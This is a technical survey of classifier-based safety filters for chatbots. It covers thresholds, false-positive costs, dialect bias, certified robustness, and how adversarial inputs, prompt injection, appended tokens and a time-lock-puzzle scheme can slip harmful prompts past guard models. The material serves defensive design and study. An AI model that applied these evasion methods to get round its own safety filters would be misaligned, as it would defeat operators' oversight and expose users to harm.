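The effort needed to update an embedding classifier for a new rule depends on its design. If it compares messages with stored examples, the operator can add or remove some of them. If it uses a linear boundary on a frozen encoder, the operator has to relabel the training texts the rule affects and retrain the boundary, which is quick once the labels exist. A fine-tuned encoder needs the new labels and a longer training run. In each case, collecting and labelling examples of the new category is most of the work.

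GLiGuard is more flexible than most encoders because its labels are part of the input. An operator can leave out a task or select only some categories without retraining. Zaratiana and colleagues claim this only for combinations of the tasks and labels that GLiGuard was trained on. They leave tests with other sets of labels to future work, so GLiGuard may not detect a new category that an operator adds to the input.

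Rewriting a generative guard's prompt is easy, but the effect on its verdicts is hard to predict. Jeon and colleagues used seven judges to label their training data. Two of them ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions and scoring methods, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.033). An operator who rewrites the prompt for a new policy therefore needs a labelled test set, even if the guard needs no training. Collecting those examples is also part of the work of retraining a classifier.

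### Instructions in the text being judged

A generative guard receives its policy and the message as one piece of text, so it may follow instructions in the message, even when code restricts its output to two labels. OpenAI's guide warns that a language model used as a guardrail has the same vulnerabilities as the model it protects, so one prompt injection could get past both.

A small choice in the code around a guard model can make the filter less reliable, as in the sample code in OpenAI's guide. The guard in that example is a language model that is meant to answer "allowed" or "not_allowed", and the code withholds the reply only if the answer is exactly "not_allowed". If the guard answers "Not allowed." or writes a sentence of explanation, the reply goes to the user. The code should release the reply only when the answer is exactly "allowed".

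An encoder with an ordinary classification head stores its policy in its weights. The message changes the embedding but not the weights that turn it into a score. The encoder has no written policy for the message to contradict and hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so an attacker can't simply tell it what to answer. It can still mislabel messages, including ones crafted to fool it.

GLiGuard is an encoder that lacks this advantage. It puts its label descriptions and the untrusted text in one sequence, and the numbers at each label's marker depend on the text, so the policy and the data mix inside the network much as they do in a generative guard. GLiGuard also isn't trained to follow instructions. In one of the published errors, it blocked a harmless marketing request that began by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so it seems to treat such phrases as signs of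 harm.

That is one example, and neither Zaratiana and colleagues nor Jeon and colleagues measured how often instructions in a text change a filter's verdict. The argument for a classification head rests on how it works rather than on a test. A designer who wants to keep the policy separate from the data needs to know where the policy is stored, which can't be inferred from the word "encoder".

OpenAI recommends combining a language-model guardrail with fixed rules or more traditional machine-learning models. An embedding classifier can fill that role.

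### Cascades

A cascade combines the two kinds of filter while using little compute. A fast classifier checks every message, allows most of them, and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate filter, often a generative guard, which makes the final decision. Since the first stage doesn't block anything, it can flag many harmless messages without annoying users.

If the first stage costs c₁ per message, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of messages, the average cost is

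c₁ + p × c₂

In Jeon and colleagues' timings, for example, their larger encoder takes 19.7 milliseconds per text. It flags 13.4% of the test items. If Llama Guard 4 then checked only the flagged items, at 917 milliseconds each, the average would be 19.7 + 0.134 × 917, or about 143 milliseconds per text, compared with 917 for Llama Guard 4 alone. Most of the test items came from attacks, so the encoder would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

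A cascade can't catch a harmful item that its first stage allows. The larger encoder catches 85.4% of harmful items and the AILuminate judge catches 79.2%. A cascade that runs the encoder first would catch at most 79.2%, if the encoder flagged everything the judge would catch, and at least 64.6%, if the 14.6% that the encoder misses didn't overlap with the 20.8% that the judge misses. The designer should therefore set the first stage's threshold low.

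Cunningham and colleagues followed this principle when they added a cascade to Anthropic's system. The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and the first stage is about a third of its size. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from their own earlier tests, which sends about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

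If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per message, the average is about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, of which the first stage accounts for 77%. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because the updated second-stage classifier by itself already used a third as much. Testers found serious weaknesses at about the same rate as before, 5 in 569,000 queries.

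The first stage now used most of the compute, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which runs on the activations of the Claude model writing the reply and adds almost no compute. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. This version uses one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier.

OpenAI also uses two tiers to monitor for biological misuse. A classifier that needs little compute passes suspicious cases to a generative model. An earlier safeguard used a language model to reason about each case. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, this "reasoning monitor" monitored OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for prompts about dangerous materials and instructed the models to withhold advice.

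Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic, while the company's earlier system had refused 0.38%. On the example chatbot, the new rate would mean 500 flagged messages a day. Even if every flag were wrong, only one user message in 2,000 would be wrongly refused. But the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful messages the system missed, and Anthropic's system checks only for help with a few kinds of weapon. A filter that caught all 1,000 of the chatbot's daily harmful messages would have to flag at least 0.1% of messages, twice the rate of Anthropic's system.

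## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of wrong labels

An embedding classifier can do harm by returning the wrong label, even though it can't write a harmful reply. If it returns "allow" for a request for a poison recipe, the language model may provide one. If it returns "block" for a parent's question about a child who has swallowed bleach, the parent gets a refusal in an emergency. Raising the threshold lets more harmful messages through and blocks fewer harmless ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

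### Errors when harm is rare

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter blocks. It is easy to confuse with the share of blocked texts that are harmless, which is 1 minus the precision. The two can differ greatly when harmful texts are rare.

About 4.8% of the test items were harmful, and the larger encoder that Jeon and colleagues tested caught 85.4% of them. It flagged 13.44% of all items with a precision of 30.4%, so 69.6% of the flagged items were harmless. These false positives made up 0.1344 × 0.696, or about 9.35%, of the test. Since 95.2% of the test was harmless, the false positive rate was 9.35 / 95.2, or about 9.8%.

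With the same error rates, a day on the example chatbot would look like this:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 854 | 146 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | about 98,000 | about 901,000 | 999,000 |

The recall is still 85.4%, but the precision is now 854 / (854 + 98,000), or about 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 blocks are wrong. The filter hasn't changed. Its precision fell because harmful items were 4.8% of the test and are only 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of messages that are harmful), r is the recall and f is the false positive rate,

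precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The calculation assumes that the error rates carry over from a test made up mostly of attacks, so the true number of wrong blocks might be lower.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would block 999 harmless messages a day. If it still caught 854 harmful ones, its precision would be 46%. The false positive rate also determines whether people can check the blocks. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 99,000 blocks takes about 825 hours a day, while reviewing 1,853 takes about 15. But lowering a filter's false positive rate requires raising its threshold, which also reduces its recall.

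AUROC, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't show the classifier's recall at a given false positive rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A designer who needs a false positive rate of 0.1% should ask for the recall at that rate.

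### PromptShield

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured recall this way for filters that detect prompt injections. They trained their own filters, also called PromptShield, on 20,000 texts and tested them on about 24,000 from other datasets. For each filter, they found the thresholds that gave four target false positive rates.

| Filter | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.5% | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.05% |
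|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, language model, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, encoder, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptGuard, Meta's predecessor to Prompt Guard 2 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

The two PromptShield filters have similar AUROCs, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the language model catches about twice as many attacks as the encoder. The encoder's detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.05% is listed as 0% because no threshold below the maximum score of 1 brought its false positive rate that low. PromptGuard has a higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

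These figures are probably somewhat too favourable. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure recall, and they acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The lowest false positive rates also depend on very few texts. Even if all 24,000 test texts had been harmless, a rate of 0.1% would mean wrongly blocking only 24 of them.

The language model's advantage over the encoder doesn't extend to every generative guard. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* compares an encoder with a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. At a false positive rate of 1%, the encoder had 44.8% recall and the reasoning guard had 10.1%. Almost all of the reasoning guard's scores were close to 0 or 1, which left few useful places to put a threshold.

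### Choosing a threshold

The operator first has to estimate how common harmful messages are. The direct method is to have people label a random sample of real traffic. If they find 10 harmful messages among 10,000, the best estimate is 0.1%, but the true rate could easily be from 0.05% to 0.18%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision for a range of base rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% at a base rate of 1% and 8.3% at a base rate of 0.1%.

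The operator then assigns a weight to each kind of error. The table applies the recall of the larger PromptShield filter to the example chatbot, assuming that the filter detects harmful messages at the same rate as prompt injections. Each wrong block counts as 1 unit, and each missed harmful message counts as 10 units in one column and 100 in the other.

| False positive rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Daily cost at 10 per miss | Daily cost at 100 per miss |
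|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05% | 525 | 500 | 5,750 | 53,000 |
| 0.1% | 347 | 999 | 4,469 | 35,699 |
| 0.5% | 122 | 4,995 | 6,215 | 17,195 |
| 1% | 52 | 9,990 | 10,510 | 15,190 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong block, a false positive rate of 0.1% leads to the least total harm of these settings, and a rate of 1% is worse than having no filter. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the 1% setting leads to the least harm. The encoder with a false positive rate of 9.8% would then lead to harm equal to about 113,000 wrong blocks a day, which is also worse than no filter. It blocks about 115 harmless messages for each harmful one, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least 115 times as bad as a wrong block.

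The acceptable number of wrong blocks depends on the kind of harm. An operator might accept thousands of wrong blocks to stop one message that would help someone build a biological weapon, but very few to stop an insult. A filter that scores each harm category separately can have a different threshold for each.

The operator can estimate a suitable false positive rate from the costs of wrong labels, but may need a lower one to keep users or limit reviewers' work. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any company would accept a filter that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. To set the threshold, the operator runs the filter on harmless validation messages not used in training and sorts their scores. For a rate of 0.1% and 10,000 messages, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Because only ten messages score above it, the true rate may be anywhere from about half to nearly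 double the target.

The validation messages should come from the traffic the filter will handle. When Jacob and colleagues set a threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on texts from applications, the rate on chatbot conversations was 0.18%, and 0.38% for a version trained without conversations.

Finally, the operator measures recall and the false positive rate on messages that were not used in training or in choosing the threshold. Recall can be much lower on these messages than expected. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a threshold that was supposed to give 80% recall, but its recall on the test data was 68.2%.

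Trying many thresholds and keeping the best also makes the results look better than they are. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, handles this by fixing a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at validation labels. It then calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each candidate. With at least 95% probability, all the limits hold at once, so the designer can pick any candidate without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the validation data, an assumption that fails when attackers change their methods.

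Retraining the filter requires a new threshold, even if the training data hasn't changed. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same encoder five times from different random starting points. The threshold that gave the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of harm

If a score were the true probability p that a message is harmful, the threshold would follow directly from the prices. Allowing the message has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

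p > cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

If letting a harmful message through is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block every message whose probability of being harmful is above 1/101, or about 0.01. But this works only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that 90% of messages scored 0.9 are harmful, and likewise for every other score.

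Many filters are poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine generative guards on twelve datasets. They grouped each guard's verdicts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right. If a group's average confidence is 95% but only 80% of its verdicts are right, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. On user prompts, even the best guard had an average calibration error of 14.4%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

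A filter can have a low calibration error and still be useless, especially when harm is rare. On the example chatbot, one message in 1,000 is harmful, so a filter that gives every message a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated. But it can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

A well-calibrated filter loses its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose half of the training texts were harmful and, in that mix, 90% of texts scoring 0.9 were harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. On the example chatbot, only 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, so the odds before looking at a message are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The odds at a score of 0.9 are then 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A message would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

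PromptGuard's scores are even less informative. In the tests by Jacob and colleagues, 17.0% of attacks and 1.8% of harmless texts scored above 0.999. At those rates, about 170 harmful and 18,000 harmless messages a day on the example chatbot would score above 0.999, so a message scoring that high would have less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

Low scores can mislead too. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 texts, 88% of them attacks. At the default threshold of 0.5, the larger version missed 93.2% of the attacks and gave those it missed an average score of 0.0107. Most of the attacks were instructions hidden in documents. Some may not fit Meta's narrow definition of "malicious", but the scores would still mislead an operator who expects the filter to catch them.

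The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the filter's logits by a number T chosen on validation data. For a filter with two labels, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the score falls to 0.75. Scores move closer to 0.5, but the messages stay in the same order, so an operator who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 gets exactly the same labels. When Lan and colleagues scaled Prompt Guard 2's scores, the average score for the missed attacks rose to 0.287, but the filter still missed all of them at a threshold of 0.5.

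A threshold chosen by counting errors on validation data doesn't need calibrated scores. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of cases that score 0.9 but have a true probability of only 0.7. Its selection method compensates by choosing a more extreme threshold, such as 0.95, but extreme thresholds are more sensitive to random variation in the validation data.

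Operators also use scores to decide which messages to send to a reviewer. Lan and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer and sent it the messages that their filters were least sure about. To miss at most 1% of attacks, they had to send it more than 91% of all messages, and the combined system still blocked over 40% of the harmless ones. Much of this overblocking came from the reviewer, whose threshold they had set to avoid misses. On the data used to set that threshold, the reviewer had blocked 98.6% of harmless messages.

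### Open guardrails on agent tasks

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* shows what can happen when an operator uses ready-made filters at their default settings. It tests ten encoders that detect prompt injections. The attacks were 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables with hidden instructions, and the harmless texts were 11,248 prompts from another dataset. The table in this section lists five of the filters, with approximate false positive rates calculated from the email results.

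| Filter | Precision, emails | Recall, emails | Precision, tables | Recall, tables | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Deepset | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 56% |
| Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Harm Guard | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 25% |

Mozilla.ai concludes that PIGuard protects well against these attacks while letting harmless prompts through. The first claim fits the results, but the second doesn't, because PIGuard blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Its precision looks good only because half of the email test and two thirds of the table test were attacks. At the example chatbot's base rate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.4%.

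The test also shows that recall on one kind of text is a poor guide to recall on another. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables. False positive rates also vary with the kind of text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard* reports a rate of 8.4% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The page marks that result as possibly contaminated, which usually means the filter may have seen the test data in training.

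Mozilla.ai also tested two language models as judges of whether an agent had called the right software function with the right details. GLIDER had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.32, while FlowJudge had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.04. With three worked examples in its prompt, FlowJudge's precision rose to about 0.6 and its recall to about 0.5, but its verdicts on the same cases often changed between runs. Neither model was trained for this task, so the results show the risk of using a filter outside its purpose.

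### Who bears the false positives

A filter wrongly blocks some users more often than others. People who work in computer security, for example, often write about attacks without carrying one out. Shire and Kim found that a filter with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they had collected from public sources. They chose difficult prompts, so the figure isn't an estimate of the rate in normal use, but an operator with many security users could see a similar rate.

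Dialect can have a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The training labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet's author was probably using, the labellers were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive.

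More recent work suggests the problem persists. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which harmful-content detectors flagged text resembling African American English disproportionately often, even when the text didn't mention race. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English.

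An overall false positive rate can hide such a difference. Suppose that 10% of the example chatbot's harmless messages are in a dialect that the filter wrongly blocks twice as often as the rest. If the overall rate is 0.1%, the rate is 0.18% for that dialect and 0.09% for everything else. The filter meets its target, but the dialect accounts for 18% of the wrong blocks. The operator has to measure the rate separately on harmless messages from each group to find the difference. Raising the threshold for everyone reduces wrong blocks but may leave the ratio unchanged, so the operator may also have to correct the training labels and retrain the filter.

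For people in crisis, a single wrong block can do serious harm. As with the questions about making a poison and treating poisoning, an encoder may place a message from someone with suicidal thoughts close to a request for a suicide method. If the filter blocks the message, a person who asked for help gets a standard refusal and may not try again. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a language model's refusal by rephrasing, whereas a message that a filter blocks never reaches the model.

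The designer can reduce this harm without weakening the output guarantee by adding a "crisis" label to the fixed set. The label could trigger a message that a person has written in advance, with a helpline number, and alert trained staff if the operator has any. A wrong "crisis" label does much less harm than a refusal, so its threshold can be low.

People can also trigger blocks on purpose. They can put text that the filter will block into material that someone else's AI system needs to read, which denies that person the service.

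## Inputs crafted to be misclassified

A text crafted to receive the wrong label is an adversarial input. Some people try to make the filter block harmless material, but for most operators it is more dangerous when someone gets it to label a harmful message "allow". The guarantee that the filter outputs only labels from a fixed list doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs "allow", which is on the list.

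Measured error rates are also a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker searches for messages the filter misses. A filter with a false negative rate of 5% could miss every message that one careful attacker sends. Attackers have evaded deployed filters, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts safety classifiers and guard models among the targets.

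### The attacker's aims and access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One goal is an integrity violation, which makes the system give the result the attacker wants, such as "allow" for a harmful message. Another is an availability breakdown, which keeps other people from using the system, for example through inputs that take unusually long to process. A third is a privacy compromise, which reveals the training data or the model.

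For an attacker who wants a wrong "allow", the main question is what they can see.

| Access | What the attacker can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exactly how any change to the input alters the score | A filter that anyone can download, such as Prompt Guard 2 |
| Scores | The score of every message they submit, which lets them estimate the effect of a change | A filter that returns its score |
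| Labels only | Which side of the threshold each message falls on | A filter that returns only "allow" or "block" |

Returning only the label makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers without the weights typically need fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. That figure comes from work on image classifiers, so it is only a rough guide for text. On the example chatbot, 1,000 queries would be 0.1% of a day's traffic, too few for the operator to notice in the total, though the operator could notice them if they came from one account.

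An attacker may not need to query the filter, because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Many filters start from the same few public encoders, so even if a designer fine-tunes one and keeps the result secret, attackers can still practise on a similar model.

Real attackers don't always use the strongest techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 of the pages as adversarial, and the people behind those pages had used simple edits instead of the optimisation methods common in research. A test that uses only sophisticated software could therefore miss attacks that a filter will face in use.

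### Why errors lie close to ordinary messages

A 30-token message, in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, has about 900,000 variants that differ from it in one token. If the filter mislabels one variant in 100,000, it mislabels about nine of them. With two changed tokens there are about 390 billion variants, and the same error rate gives 3.9 million wrong labels. Most variants are nonsense, but an attacker needs only one mislabeled variant that keeps the message's harmful meaning.

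A training set of tens of thousands of texts covers almost none of these variants. Training finds a boundary that separates the examples, but the boundary can run anywhere between them. It may also depend on features that were only correlated with harm in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give a similar explanation for image classifiers, which may rely on features that don't match what people perceive.

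In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise harmful prompts, and it caught all 120 in their test set. They then attacked it with full access to its weights, adding 12 tokens to each prompt. The filter caught none of the altered prompts, although each still contained the full harmful request.

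### The margin certificate

Some filters come with a certificate, a proof that the label stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For a linear boundary on a frozen embedding, the proof takes a few lines. The score z is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, with weights w, plus a constant, and the filter blocks when z is above zero. If the embedding moves by a list of changes δ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. By the cosine formula, this sum equals |w| × |δ| × cos(w, δ). A cosine is never below −1, so the score can fall by at most |w| × |δ|, and the label can't change while |w| × |δ| is less than z. The certified distance is therefore

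z / |w|

Suppose a message has a score of 0.6 and the weights have a norm, or length, of 2. Moving the embedding by less than 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 cannot change "block" to "allow". A move of exactly 0.3 in the worst direction brings the score to zero, and the filter allows the message.

That worst move can be spread over many small changes. If the embedding has 768 entries and all the weights are the same size, each weight is about 0.072. Changing every entry by 0.011 in the unfavourable direction lowers the score by 768 × 0.072 × 0.011, or about 0.61, which is enough.

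Designers can also certify a whole region. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) represents regions of harmful meaning as boxes, with a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate, and checks whether the classifier's output stays above the threshold throughout the box. Suppose the two weights are 1.6 and 1.2 and the score at the centre is 0.6. If each coordinate can vary by 0.1, the lowest score in the box is 0.6 − 0.1 × (1.6 + 1.2) = 0.32, so the filter blocks everything in it. If each can vary by 0.25, the lowest score is −0.1, so the filter allows part of the box.

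*Beyond Red-Teaming* applies this check to three toxicity classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Every box configuration tested contained a hole. But a point in a box may not be the embedding of any real text, so a hole suggests, but does not prove, that a real message could get past the classifier.

The same gap between embeddings and text limits the margin certificate. An attacker changes words, and the encoder determines how far the embedding moves, so the attacker can't move it by 0.29 in a chosen direction. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and replacing one word gives a new embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the old one. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.90), or about 0.45. The score could then fall by as much as 0.89, from 0.6 to −0.29, so the certificate can't rule out that the label changes, or that it stays the same.

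A designer can measure how far the embedding moves for a sample of edits to get an idea of whether 0.3 is a large or small distance for a particular encoder, but the sample can't cover billions of possible edits. An attacker also doesn't have to stay close to any particular wording and can rewrite the whole message, as long as the request remains intelligible to the language model.

### Certificates that count edits

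Distance between texts is better measured in edits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, recommends the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. If a classifier's score can change by at most 1 per edit, and a message scores 2.5 above the threshold, no two edits can change its label.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained classifiers with such a limit built in. Certifying a text takes one run of the network, which is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. For 38.8% of the texts in AG-News, a set of news articles, the classifier was right and provably stayed right after any single-character edit. For two edits, the share was 13.9%. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a program that always gave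 the same answer would score about 25% for any number of edits. These certificates are still far too weak for a safety filter.

**Erase-and-check.** Kumar and colleagues got much stronger results by assuming the attacker can only add tokens, in the simplest case at the end. The software checks the full message, then erases the last token and checks again, up to a chosen maximum number of erasures. If any version gets "block", so does the message. Suppose someone adds 15 tokens to a harmful prompt and the maximum is 20. After 15 erasures, the software checks the original prompt. If the filter blocks that prompt, the attack fails whatever the 15 tokens are.

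The filter therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as it does without one. Without an attack, it caught 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT was tested on only 120 prompts, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the message, the software has to try every combination of erased tokens, and the computation required rises steeply. The table lists the average times that Kumar and colleagues measured for harmless prompts, the number of versions of a 30-token message, and the number of processors the example chatbot would need.

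| Scattered tokens covered | Versions to check | Time per message | Graphics processors for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 466 | 0.32 seconds | 4 |
| 4 | 31,931 | 4.59 seconds | 54 |
| 6 | 768,212 | 28.11 seconds | 326 |

False positives are another drawback, since each extra version is another chance to block a harmless message. DistilBERT wrongly blocked two of 120 harmless prompts (1.7%) when the software erased blocks of up to 30 tokens. At that rate, the example chatbot would wrongly block about 17,000 messages a day. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions, which took under 0.03 seconds and caught over 90% of attacked prompts. This is much faster, but the proof no longer applies. No variant of the method covers an attacker who replaces words in the harmful request instead of adding to it.

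**Randomised smoothing** defends against replaced words by turning the classification into a vote. The software makes many copies of the message, keeps a random selection of words in each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes a few words can affect only the copies that contain at least one of them.

If a message has N words, each copy keeps k of them and the attacker changes r, the share of copies with no changed word is

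ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from N. The attacker controls at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. Each of those votes can move from "block" to "allow", which narrows the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if the lead of "block" over "allow", as a share of all votes, is greater than 2 × (1 − ρ).

If each copy of a 20-word message keeps 5 words, one changed word appears in 25% of copies. If "block" leads the original vote by 80% to 20%, the worst possible result is 55% to 45%, so the label stays the same. Two changed words appear in 45% of copies, so "block" needs about 95% of the original vote to guarantee the label. Three changed words appear in 60%, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee it.

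*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses the same fraction but requires only a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, which is too weak for an arbitrary classifier. With three changed words, it would certify a label with a lead of 21 points, even though the attacker could control 60% of the votes. *CERT-ED* (2024) avoids this problem. It deletes words at random and certifies the label against any mixture of word insertions, deletions and replacements up to a fixed number.

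A smoothed filter has to recognise harm from fragments, so it loses accuracy on ordinary messages. It also has to classify many copies of each message. With 1,000 copies per message, the example chatbot would need almost 12,000 classifications a second, which would take about 50 of the machines on which Jeon and colleagues timed their smaller encoder.

Some certificates also depend on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM alters copies of a prompt and combines a language model's responses to them. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but its numbers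 could be wrong for a new kind of attack.

### The impossibility theorem

All of these certificates hold only if the attacker's changes to the text are limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) drops that condition and proves that, for some language models, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

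The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can create quickly but which takes anyone else a long time to solve. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. With n = 55 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The maker can take a shortcut because they know that 55 is 5 × 11. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 leaves 24, and dividing 2²⁴ by 55 leaves 16, the same answer. With large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes only a few thousand multiplications.

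In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful prompt with a key that is the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted prompt together look like random bits. The attacker then runs a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing randomly between words, but uses these bits to make the choices. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. The language model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, so if it accepts nearly all innocent prompts, it must accept nearly all of the attacker's too.

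The theorem assumes that nobody can speed up the squaring without knowing the primes, even with many processors. Nobody has proved this, although decades of cryptographic practice support it. A quantum computer would break this puzzle, but cryptographers have built others that may resist one. The theorem also requires innocent prompts to vary enough to hide the encrypted text.

A small encoder guarding a much larger model easily meets the theorem's condition on speed, so nobody can prove that such a filter will catch every harmful prompt for every model it might guard. But the theorem shows only that a vulnerable model exists, and the model in the proof contains instructions for decoding hidden prompts. An ordinary chatbot that can't decode the prompt would just answer the innocent text.

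Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often any existing filter fails. They are right that filtering without access to the model's internals is impossible "in principle" if the filter must work with every possible model, but an operator needs one that works with a particular model.

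The theorem does point to a weakness that an attacker can exploit without cryptography. The language model may be able to interpret messages that the encoder can't. Replacing the chatbot's model with a more capable one can widen that gap, even if the filter stays the same.

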